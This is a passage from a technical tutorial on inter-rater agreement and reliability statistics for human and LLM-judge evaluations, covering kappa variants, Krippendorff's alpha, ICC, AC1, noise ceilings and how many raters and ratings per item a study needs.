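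Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, but the ratings can come from different people. It counts a near miss as a full disagreement. The number of raters also limits how low kappa can go. When three people choose between two labels, at least two must agree, so at least a third of the rater pairs match. Menzner and Leidner suggest reporting this minimum because it explains why a coefficient may be unable to become strongly negative.

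Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works with distances:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement, the average distance between two ratings of the same item, with expected disagreement, the average distance between any two ratings in the whole table. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. For ordered categories, it grows with the number of ratings that fall between the two categories. Alpha can handle missing ratings because it uses every item with at least two. With complete data and unordered labels, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction that shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

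The choice of distance also affects measured agreement in real data. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had three people score 43 answers from a university chatbot for correctness, from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa was 0.519 and ordinal alpha was 0.687. The raters often split between 1 and 2, which ordinal alpha counts as a small disagreement and Fleiss' kappa as a complete one. Linear-weighted kappa, averaged over the three pairs of raters, was 0.60.

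### Severe raters and the intraclass correlation

Some raters see more sycophancy than others in every reply. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on what the study will do with the scores, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in different forms for this reason. It suits numerical ratings and measures the share of their variance that comes from differences between items:

- one-way: items / (items + everything else)
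- two-way, absolute agreement: items / (items + raters + residual)
- two-way, consistency: items / (items + residual)

Each word in these formulas stands for a variance. "Raters" is the variance in how severe raters are on average, and "residual" is the variance left after accounting for items and raters. The one-way form is for studies in which different people rate different items, so differences in severity can't be separated from the other noise. The usual two-way formulas require every rater to rate every item, but a statistical model can estimate the variances from an incomplete table if the raters have enough items in common.

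Two raters can rank replies in the same order without giving any reply the same score. For example, one rater might give four replies scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, while another gives the same replies 4, 6, 8 and 10.

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, one-way | 0.74 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Alpha, squared differences | 0.71 |
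| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |

The consistency form would be reasonable if both people rated every reply and the team cared only about the ranking. It would be wrong for estimating how many replies score 7 or more, because the two raters would give very different answers. It would also be wrong for the main invented study, even for ranking, because only three of the 30 raters score each reply, and a reply that happens to get three severe raters will look worse than it is. The single-rater reliability of 0.40 in that study is therefore a one-way ICC. With many items, alpha with squared differences gives nearly the same figure.

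Every form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has a version for the average of several raters, which gives a higher value than the version for a single rater. Readers need to know the form and the number of raters to interpret a result such as "ICC = 0.80".

| Coefficient | Suits | Missing ratings | Ordered scale | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels | Uses the pairs available | Ignores order | Lowers it |
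| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Drops items that only one person rated | Ignores order | Usually lowers it |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered categories | Drops items that only one person rated | Gives partial credit | Usually lowers it |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters, categories | Needs equal numbers of ratings per item | Ignores order | Usually lowers it |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale | Uses every item with two or more ratings | Depends on the distance chosen | Usually lowers it |
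| ICC | Numerical scores | Depends on the form | Uses the size of differences | Lowers all but the consistency form |

### Rare labels and the Pander Score

Many safety properties are rare, so raters often give nearly every item the same label, which makes agreement coefficients hard to interpret. One validation of a sycophancy metric is an extreme case.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's support for a claim follows the user's apparent belief. Language models wrote roughly 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, from users who seem to believe the claim, doubt it or have no view. Judges estimated how probable each prompt and each reply makes the claim sound. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's probability on the prompt's, with both in log-odds. At a score of 20, replies move about a fifth as far as the prompts do.

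A model that changes its answer because the user has supplied good evidence isn't being sycophantic. Two different models therefore also screen each prompt for substantial new evidence, and the pipeline drops any prompt that either one flags.

The team tested the judges in two studies on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid participants, with 200 items in each. In the reply study, 99 people gave 1,883 ratings of how probable a reply made a claim sound. In the prompt study, 168 people rated prompts for the user's apparent belief and then for new evidence. Many participants rushed. In the reply study, 71% of the ratings took less than the estimated reading time, and only 45% were from people who had passed both attention checks. The team kept ratings from people who had passed both checks and said they understood the item, then dropped items with too few remaining ratings. It required four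 ratings per reply but only three per prompt, because only 43 prompts had four.

After filtering, the judges' scores had a Pearson correlation with the median human rating of 0.77 for 147 replies and 0.83 for 114 prompts. On replies, the judges also predicted the other raters' consensus better than a single rater did. The filters left 673 of the 1,883 ratings of replies, so these results apply to careful readers.

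The check on new evidence went badly. It covered 77 prompts:

| | Raters: new evidence | Raters: none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: new evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Judge: none | 5 | 71 |

The judge and the raters agreed on 71 of 77 prompts, or 92%, but they never flagged the same prompt. The agreement expected by chance is (1/77 × 5/77) + (76/77 × 72/77), which is also 92%, so kappa is −0.02. Botas and colleagues call this check uninformative because flags were so rare and raters reported that the task confused them.

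If the judge's single flag had been among the raters' five, agreement would have risen to 95% and kappa to 0.32, the highest kappa possible with those flag counts. The sample is too small to show whether the judge can recognise new evidence, whichever coefficient the team uses.

#### Coefficients that adjust for prevalence

Two coefficients are popular as remedies. One is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for two labels fixes expected agreement at 0.5. The other is Gwet's AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives its expected agreement as

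expected agreement = Σ p(1 − p) / (number of labels − 1)

where p is each label's share of all ratings. This never exceeds 0.5, and it falls towards zero as one label takes over, while kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1. For the 77 prompts, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.92.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all ratings fall in one category. When one rater gives every item the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is exactly zero even if the other rater nearly always agrees. This happened on some sets of items in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes weighted kappas that varied widely, even falling below zero, on scales where one rating dominated. On a count with well-spread values, the study's weighted kappas were 0.91 and 0.85. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations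 in which AC1 often varied less between samples than kappa did. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa for skewed data and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead.

There is also a substantive argument for counting shared absences as agreement. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers inspecting an aircraft against a checklist of defects, where most boxes should be empty and part of the job is to confirm that they are.

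However, neither PABAK nor AC1 shows whether raters can find the rare cases. With two labels, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus 1, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement. AC1 can be high even when agreement is no better than chance. If two raters each flag 5% of items at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of items, kappa will be about 0, and AC1 will be about 0.90.

That should affect how people read published values. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct. It reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878 among three annotators for labels of refusal and compliance, which were both common. For the check that its harmless prompts were harmless, it reports an AC1 of 0.894. Annotators who each flagged a random 5% of prompts would reach about the same AC1, but random labeling would not produce the kappa. This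 doesn't mean that the annotators flagged prompts at random, but the share of prompts they called harmless would be more useful than either coefficient for showing that most of them were.

Changing the set of items can also move Cohen's kappa and AC1 in opposite directions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) had four AI systems read company filings and varied which documents it counted. This change brought the two labels closer to equal frequency. Kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of systems, only because the expected agreement used in each coefficient moved in opposite directions. A researcher who chose a coefficient after seeing these results could report either an improvement or a decline.

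Menzner and Leidner, following Vach and Gerke, conclude that AC1 measures something different from kappa and is not a corrected version of it. They recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with raw agreement, label frequencies and at least one alternative coefficient.

For a safety flag, the table of counts is probably the most useful thing to publish. It also gives the agreement on positive cases:

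positive agreement = 2 × (items both flagged) / (A's flags + B's flags)

This figure is zero for the evidence flag. When a label is very rare, kappa comes close to this figure, so a low kappa often reflects a real failure to flag the same items. Botas and colleagues also compared the two screening models, using only the prompts for which a good reply has to be truthful about the claim. The models agreed 98.4% of the time with a kappa of 0.28, and the team attributes the low kappa to the rarity of flags. But one model flagged 0.6% of prompts and the other 1.5%, and they disagreed on 1.6%, so they can have flagged only about 0.25% in common. Most of the flagged prompts were therefore flagged by only one model. The pipeline drops a prompt if either model flags it, which reduces the effect of this disagreement but can't catch evidence that both models miss.

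A better validation would give the raters many more prompts the judge flagged, along with a random sample of the rest. The team would then need to weight the results to match the true proportions of flagged and unflagged prompts before estimating an error rate.

### Norman and colleagues on 21 judges

A large gap between raw agreement and kappa can have a simpler cause than rare labels. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons in which people chose one of two replies or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply.

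On MT-Bench, every judge's exact match with the human label was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which exact match doesn't correct for, and conclude that the raw figures greatly overstate how well judges discriminate.

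The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation for MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues describe its three labels as balanced, which makes expected agreement about a third. Then an exact match of 0.849 gives

kappa = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77,

not 0.51. Chance correction accounts for about 8 of the 34 points. To get from 0.849 to 0.511, expected agreement would have to be 0.69, which is far too high for three equally common labels.

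Most of the remaining gap seems to come from comparing different items. Norman and colleagues' exact match leaves out items that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. If the three labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, report that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties and 66% with them. The 66% is close to the newer study's level and gives a kappa of 0.49 under the same assumption. So the judges in the newer study probably do well when people have a clear preference and badly when people see a tie, rather than guessing.

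On RewardBench, where one reply is always preferred, the same calculation with two equally likely labels converts Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.956 to a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. On JudgeBench, it gives 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.84, and the reason for the difference is less clear. Reporting a chance-corrected coefficient is still good advice, provided that the coefficient and the raw agreement are calculated on the same items.

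RewardBench also illustrates how kappa depends on label frequencies. Its standard loader always puts the preferred reply first, so the correct label is always "A", and kappa was zero for every judge. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

#### Repeatable but biased judges

Norman and colleagues also measured how well judges agreed with themselves by running each comparison three to five times and calculating alpha across the runs. To measure position bias, they showed each pair of replies in both orders. A fair judge should choose the reply shown first about half the time, so they defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of times the judge chose that reply.

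| Judge | Alpha across runs | Position bias | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |

These figures are for MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and had the strongest position bias. The two are compatible, because a judge that always chose the first reply would give the same verdict on every run. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the replies changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts. High agreement between runs shows only that a judge will probably repeat its verdicts, including the wrong ones.

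### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often translate coefficients into words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but offered them as a useful guide. The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, which advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between the two.

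Neither scheme is based on evidence about how much error a particular study can tolerate, and the labels don't transfer between coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values. Researchers also use the labels loosely. For the correctness ratings described above, Farinas and colleagues called agreement "substantial" based on alpha and "moderate" based on Fleiss' kappa. Elsewhere they call an alpha of 0.553 substantial, which would be moderate on Landis and Koch's scale and too low for even tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's.

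A coefficient may also be low because the items differ too little from each other. In the invented study, 40% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between replies and 60% from noise, so alpha would be about 0.40 and would fail Krippendorff's test. If the team had chosen replies with three times as much variance between them, the same raters, with the same noise, would have reached an alpha of about 120 / (120 + 60) = 0.67.

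The chatbot study may contain a real case of this. Its raters also scored whether the university's documents supported each answer, with an alpha of 0.894. When they used the same scale to score answers from a less compressed version of the same model, alpha on a matched set of answers was 0.661. By Krippendorff's standard, the first set of ratings was reliable and the second was not quite usable, though the raters had hardly become worse at their task.

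A study can still be good when individual raters have low agreement, provided it averages enough ratings per item. Some disagreement also reflects defensible differences of opinion. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, two people agreed on 63% to 67% of MT-Bench comparisons. If the three labels were equally common, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.45 to 0.50. Requiring a kappa of 0.67 would have ruled out one of the most widely used sets of human preferences.

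The remedy for a low coefficient depends on where the raters disagree. If one rater always gives higher scores, the team can adjust for severity or explain the scale again. If the disagreements cluster in one category, its definition probably needs revision. If they are scattered evenly, more ratings per item will help.

A high coefficient needs checking too, because raters can make the same mistake. The four systems that read company filings had a Fleiss' kappa above 0.82. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* also fitted a statistical model that infers each system's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. When all four said that a filing stated no threshold, the model estimated a probability below 1 in 10,000 that they were wrong. But the model used only the systems' answers, which would have been the same if all four had missed a threshold. Finding shared errors requires evidence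 from outside the group, such as an expert's careful reading of a few items on which all the raters agreed.

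## How many raters and how many ratings per item

A team that averages several ratings of each item has to choose k, the number of ratings per item, and the size of the pool, the number of different people who supply the ratings. In the invented sycophancy study, k is 3 and the pool has 30 people. Three people who each rated all 300 replies would also produce 900 ratings with a k of 3, but the result would depend heavily on who those three people were.

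Published studies often omit the total number of annotators. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems and found that 58 did not report it.

### Who rates which items

In a fully crossed design, every rater rates every item. One of the few large examples is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. A severe rater does little harm to the ranking in a crossed design, because the severity shifts every item's mean by the same amount. But crossing is expensive. If all 30 raters in the invented study scored all 300 replies, the team would pay for 9,000 ratings.

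A batched design divides the items into groups, and the same few people rate everything in a group. Steen and Markert used 20 batches of 25 summaries. Three annotators rated each batch and nobody rated more than one, so the study used 60 annotators. Batches suit crowdsourcing because each person gets a task of reasonable length, but a batch can look worse than the others just because its raters were severe.

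With random assignment, each item gets its own random draw from the pool of raters, so differences in rater severity add noise to each item's mean. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) had 304 people each answer 55 questions about randomly sampled descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline". The invented study also uses random assignment.

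The study could instead use ten batches, each holding the five models' replies to six prompts, with three raters per batch, which still makes 900 ratings from 30 people. Keeping the replies to a prompt together would help to compare the models. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this on professional translators' ratings of machine translation. It measured stability as the probability that every significant difference between systems in one study would point the same way in a repeat. For English to German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment.

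Another way to deal with severity is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. If severity accounted for 15 of the 60 percentage points of noise in the invented study, removing it completely would raise single-rater reliability from 0.40 to 40/85, or 0.47. But standardising assumes raters saw comparable items. If one batch really contains more sycophantic replies, the adjustment removes that difference too. Riley and colleagues recommend standardising only weakly, because it helped most in studies that had ignored their other advice.

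Some studies mix designs. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, asked people how safe they would feel in places shown in street photographs. Everyone saw the same 16 "anchor" images, then a selection from 480 others. Anchors let researchers compare raters directly. However, the researchers had chosen as anchors the images their classifier was most confident about, so agreement on them might not represent agreement on the rest.

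### The reliability of an average

How much averaging helps follows from a simple model in which a rating is the item's true value plus an error. "True value" here means only the average rating that the item would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Let V be the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors. In these terms, single-rater reliability is

r = V / (V + E).

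The mean of k ratings contains the same true value. If different raters' errors are independent, the variance of their average is E/k, so

reliability of the mean = V / (V + E/k).

Dividing the top and bottom by V + E gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the mean = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

In the invented study, r is 0.40. Three ratings per item give a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and six give 2.4/3, or 0.80. Twelve ratings raise it only to 0.89.

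The formula also converts the correlation between two halves of a panel into the reliability of the full panel. Parkinson and colleagues randomly split each photograph's raters in two, averaged each half's ratings and correlated the averages across photographs. The mean correlation over 2,000 splits was 0.356. The full panel has twice as many raters as each half, so its reliability is 2 × 0.356 / 1.356, or 0.525.

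Ratings that are unreliable individually can therefore be quite usable when averaged. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) collected 12 creativity ratings for each of a large set of drawings made by language models. Agreement between individual raters was only 0.25 (Krippendorff's alpha). If 0.25 is the reliability of one rating, the formula gives 0.80 for the mean of 12, which matches the reported figure.

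### The noise ceiling

Noise in the ratings limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Let M be the metric's score, T the true value and Y the mean rating. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the metric, they add nothing on average to the covariance between M and Y. They only make Y more spread out. Hence

corr(M, Y) = corr(M, T) × SD(T) / SD(Y) = corr(M, T) × √(reliability of the mean).

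A perfect metric would have a correlation of 1 with the true values, so its correlation with the mean ratings would be the square root of the mean ratings' reliability, which is called the noise ceiling. In the invented study, the ceiling is √0.67, or 0.82. With six ratings per reply, it would be 0.89.

The ceiling on a metric's correlation with the panel's average rating is the square root of that average's reliability, not the reliability itself. The reliability, 0.67 in the invented study, is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of three raters. The factor √0.67 applies twice there because both panels are noisy, but only once when a metric is compared with one panel, because the metric contains no rater noise. Wan and colleagues call the reliability of the mean (an intraclass correlation) a "natural upper bound" in one sentence, although the formula that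 follows correctly takes the square root.

The creativity ratings provide a real example. Their reliability was 0.80, yet an automated scorer correlated with them at 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.87) on drawings it had not been trained on. If reliability were the ceiling, the scorer would have exceeded it. The actual ceiling is the square root of 0.80, or 0.89, which leaves the scorer some room for improvement. Treating reliability as the ceiling makes metrics look better than they are. In the invented study, it would mean dividing 0.60 by 0.67 to get 0.90, which would make a fairly good judge look almost faultless.

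Wan and colleagues also use "ceiling" for the average correlation between one rater and the mean of the others. In the invented study, that would be about √(0.40 × 0.57), or 0.48, where 0.57 is the reliability of two ratings. This ceiling describes a typical rater, so a metric can exceed it, as some of the language models Wan and colleagues tested did.

#### Correcting a correlation for noise

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the judge's correlation with the true values. This correction for attenuation gives 0.60/0.82, or 0.73, for the invented study. The team should therefore expect the judge to correlate at about 0.73 with the average of an unlimited number of similar raters. The correction is derived for Pearson's coefficient, so the result is approximate for the Spearman correlation used here.

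The correction is most useful for comparing results based on ratings of different quality. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) had language models score how strongly various properties apply to a word, and compared the scores with ratings from 921 people. The raters saw each word either alone or in a sentence written to weaken or strengthen the property.

| Word shown | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of eight | Ceiling | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
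|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| In a weakening sentence | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| In a strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The observed correlations suggest that the models do best on words alone. After correction, they do equally well with weakening sentences, where the observed correlation was lower because people agreed less. The third corrected correlation is still lower, but its confidence interval, from 0.67 to 0.82, overlaps the others.

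Items in Kolling and colleagues' study had between 8 and 20 ratings. The ceiling depends on the number of ratings per item, k, so they drew eight ratings per item at random, calculated every statistic on that sample, and averaged the results over 20 such draws.

#### When the correction misleads

The "true value" includes mistakes that raters share. If the whole panel mistakes a warm tone for sycophancy, a judge that makes the same mistake can have a corrected correlation close to 1. Where people hold opposing but defensible views, 0.73 is the judge's correlation with a compromise between those views.

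The derivation also requires the raters' errors to be unrelated to the metric. This assumption fails if raters see the metric's score before giving their own, or if developers tune the metric on the same ratings they later use to test it. Shared noise then inflates the observed correlation, and dividing by the ceiling inflates it further.

Reliability has to be estimated on the same kind of items as the correlation. As calculated earlier, single-rater reliability would be 0.67 if the true variance between replies were three times as large. If the team used that figure, it would calculate a ceiling of 0.93 and a corrected correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.73.

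Even the right reliability coefficient is only an estimate. The corrected correlation in the invented study would be 0.80 if single-rater reliability were really 0.30, and 0.69 if it were 0.50. In small studies, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. A confidence interval for the corrected correlation has to account for uncertainty in both the observed correlation and the reliability.

Spearman's original correction also divides by the square root of the metric's own reliability. For a judge whose scores vary from run to run, this estimates how well the judge would do if its scores were averaged over many runs. A team that plans to run the judge only once should omit this division, because the scores its users get will contain the same run-to-run noise.

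A low ceiling doesn't explain every poor result, either. Parkinson and colleagues' classifier correlated at only 0.262 with people's mean safety ratings. A second version, 44% better on the benchmark used to develop it, reached 0.250, and the two versions' predictions correlated with each other at only 0.155. The researchers suggest that some shared outside constraint limited both versions, but it can't be rater noise. Both were at about a third of the ceiling, and noise shrinks every correlation by the same factor, so a better classifier would still have correlated more strongly with the ratings. The researchers' other explanation, that they had trained both versions on 49 photographs from a different country and camera, is more convincing.

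Parkinson and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the number of ratings per item and the uncorrected correlation alongside the ceiling. This also makes mistakes easier to find. For example, they give the square root of 0.525 as 0.737, when it is 0.725, though the corrected correlation rounds to 0.36 either way.

### Spending a fixed budget

A team that can afford B ratings can collect k ratings for each of B/k items. A higher k raises the correlation to expect, but it leaves fewer items and so makes the estimate less certain. Let ρ be the judge's correlation with the true values. The expected correlation with the mean ratings is ρ times the ceiling. The standard error of a weak correlation, which measures its typical sampling error, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of items, or √(k/B). Dividing the first by the second gives

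signal / error ≈ ρ × √( B·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) ).

The number of ratings per item appears only in the denominator, so the best way to detect a correlation is to rate as many items as possible once each.

For the invented study's 900 ratings and a ρ of 0.73, the formula gives about 14 with 900 replies rated once and 10 with 300 replies rated three times. The approximation is rough for correlations this strong. A standard refinement, Fisher's z transformation, gives about 15 and 12:

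| Ratings per reply | Replies | Reliability of the mean | Expected correlation | Signal / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 15 |
| 2 | 450 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 13 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 12 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 8 |

The highest correlation in the table comes from one of the weakest designs. Researchers who want to publish a high correlation have an incentive to choose a large k, but most of the resulting increase would disappear if everyone corrected for noise.

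A ratio of about 2 is enough to rule out a correlation of zero, so every design in the table would easily detect this judge's correlation with human ratings. The choice of design matters more when the correlation is weak. If ρ were 0.2, the ratio would be 3.8 with one rating per reply, 2.8 with three and 1.8 with ten.

Single ratings have a much smaller advantage when the aim is to estimate ρ precisely. If the team knew the reliability exactly, the standard error of the corrected correlation would be about 0.041 with 900 items rated once each and 0.045 with 300 items rated three times each. All these figures are valid only if items are independent, but replies to the same prompt usually aren't.

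The calculation also assumes that new items are free. That is nearly true of short chatbot replies, but not of long agent transcripts that take hours of computing to produce. If each new item costs as much as c ratings, the best number of ratings per item for detecting a correlation is

k = √( c × (1 − r) / r ),

or 1 if the result is lower. With r at 0.40, three ratings per item are ideal when a new item costs as much as six ratings. And if the team has only 40 transcripts of some rare behaviour, extra ratings are the only thing left to buy.

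#### Why some items still need several ratings

With one rating per item, nobody can calculate the raters' reliability, so the team could not tell what a correlation of 0.46 meant. It might come from a judge with a ρ of 0.73 and raters with a reliability of 0.40, or from a perfect judge and raters with a reliability of 0.22. The first case would call for a better judge, and the second for better instructions to raters.

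Single ratings are also a poor basis for decisions about individual items. A team checking whether the judge wrongly flagged a reply needs to know what people think of that reply, and one person's rating is mostly noise.

A compromise is to rate most items once and a random subset several times. With 900 ratings, the team could rate 600 replies once and another 100 three times. It could then estimate single-rater reliability from the 100 repeated replies with a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.04 if it rated 300 replies three times. The subset has to be random because reliability on hand-picked or disputed replies would not apply to the others. To keep k equal, the team can pick one rating at random for each of the 700 replies, correlate these ratings with the judge's scores, repeat this many times and average the correlations. It would then divide the average by √0.40.

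### Why published advice conflicts

Recommendations range from one rating per item to more than a hundred, largely because researchers are estimating different things.

Riley and colleagues studied how to get a stable ranking of translation systems by average score. They simulated studies by sampling real ratings of 181 documents, each rated by three people from a pool of six or seven. Rankings were consistently more stable when a given number of documents were rated once than when half as many were rated twice. For summaries, Steen and Markert likewise found that, at equal cost, giving each annotator separate documents always had more power to detect differences between systems than having several annotators judge the same ones.

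The algebra explains both results. The variance of a system's average score, over B/k items with k ratings each, is

(V + E) / B × (1 + (k − 1)·r).

This contains the same factor that penalises repeated ratings in the formula for detecting a correlation. Noise in single ratings hardly matters because it averages out over items. Steen and Markert's annotators had an alpha of only 0.22 on coherence, but the average scores for the five sets of summaries correlated at 0.96 between halves of the data that shared no annotators or documents.

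Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. In their simulation, one model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ratings, and a second model's answers contain added noise. They looked for the smallest budget that could show the first model to be better at p ≤ 0.05. The answer depended heavily on the measure:

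| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 (tweets) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 (tweets) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

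For accuracy, which compares the majority answers of the model and the raters, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five datasets. Total variation compares the whole distribution of answers to each item, and one or two ratings are too few to show that distribution. Korn and Welty (2026) similarly recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* collecting more items to match the majority vote and using more raters to capture the range of opinion.

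The large values of k need care. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because it adds noise to the second model's answers on every item. A real model may fail on one kind of prompt and do well on the rest, and a sample of eight items could easily miss that failure. k is also the number of answers each model gives per item, so raising it requires more model answers as well as more human ratings. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval rather than the smallest p-value, the best k for total variation fell to between 1 and 8 on all five datasets.

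Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations with numerical scores. When they compared models by average absolute error, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance. When they counted the items on which one model came closer to the human mean than the other, adding items helped more.

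Absolute error behaves this way because a distance can't be negative. Suppose that a reply's true value is 5 and that single ratings are either 3 or 7, equally often. A metric that gives the reply a 5 is always 2 points from the rating, and one that gives it 5.5 is 1.5 or 2.5 points away, which also averages 2. Single ratings can't show which metric is better, however many such replies the team collects. If the ratings were more varied, the difference in average distance would be small instead of zero. The mean of many ratings of one reply would be close to 5 and would show that the first metric is better. In a correlation, by contrast, rater errors push the covariance up on some items and down on others, so they cancel across items.

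These studies all compare systems, and none correlates an automated metric's scores with human ratings. The fixed-budget calculation is therefore a better guide for item-level correlation than their recommended values of k. Their findings on absolute error and total variation are relevant to a team that also wants to know whether its judge gives the right score, or whether the judge's scores are distributed like human ratings. That team needs more ratings per item, at least on a subset of items.

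### How many different people

If the pool of raters is too small, adding items or ratings per item cannot make up for it. Suppose that the judge's correlation with individual raters has a standard deviation of 0.15 across raters, because they differ in what they count as sycophancy. The average correlation over three raters would then have a standard error of at least 0.15/√3, or about 0.09, however many replies they rated. With 30 raters, that minimum would be about 0.03.

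Standard significance tests ignore this source of error. Steen and Markert measured the effect by simulating studies in which all systems were equally good but each annotator had individual preferences. Each study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three annotators made all the judgements, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of studies instead of the expected 5%. Three annotators could by chance prefer the same system, and the tests treated their hundreds of judgements as independent evidence for it. Even with 60 annotators, the rate was about three percentage points too high. Tests that account for annotators can avoid these false positives, but they had little power to find real differences when there were few annotators.

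Dividing the ratings unevenly has a similar effect to using fewer raters. If six of the 30 raters in the invented study supplied half the ratings, the pool would be equivalent to only about 19 equally busy raters (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares). Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, although their evidence is mixed. Equal shares made rankings more stable for English to German but less stable for English to Chinese, where pairs of raters agreed less on single documents but more on the overall ranking.

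#### Resampling raters as well as items

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recalculating a statistic on many random resamples of the data. Most studies resample only the items, which shows how much the result might change with different items but the same raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared ways of including the raters. For the fully crossed DICES data, they resampled conversations and raters separately, keeping all of each chosen rater's ratings of the chosen conversations. For the toxicity data, in which the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch, they resampled batches, then comments and raters within each batch. They compared these methods with resampling items and then individual ratings within each item, ignoring who gave them.

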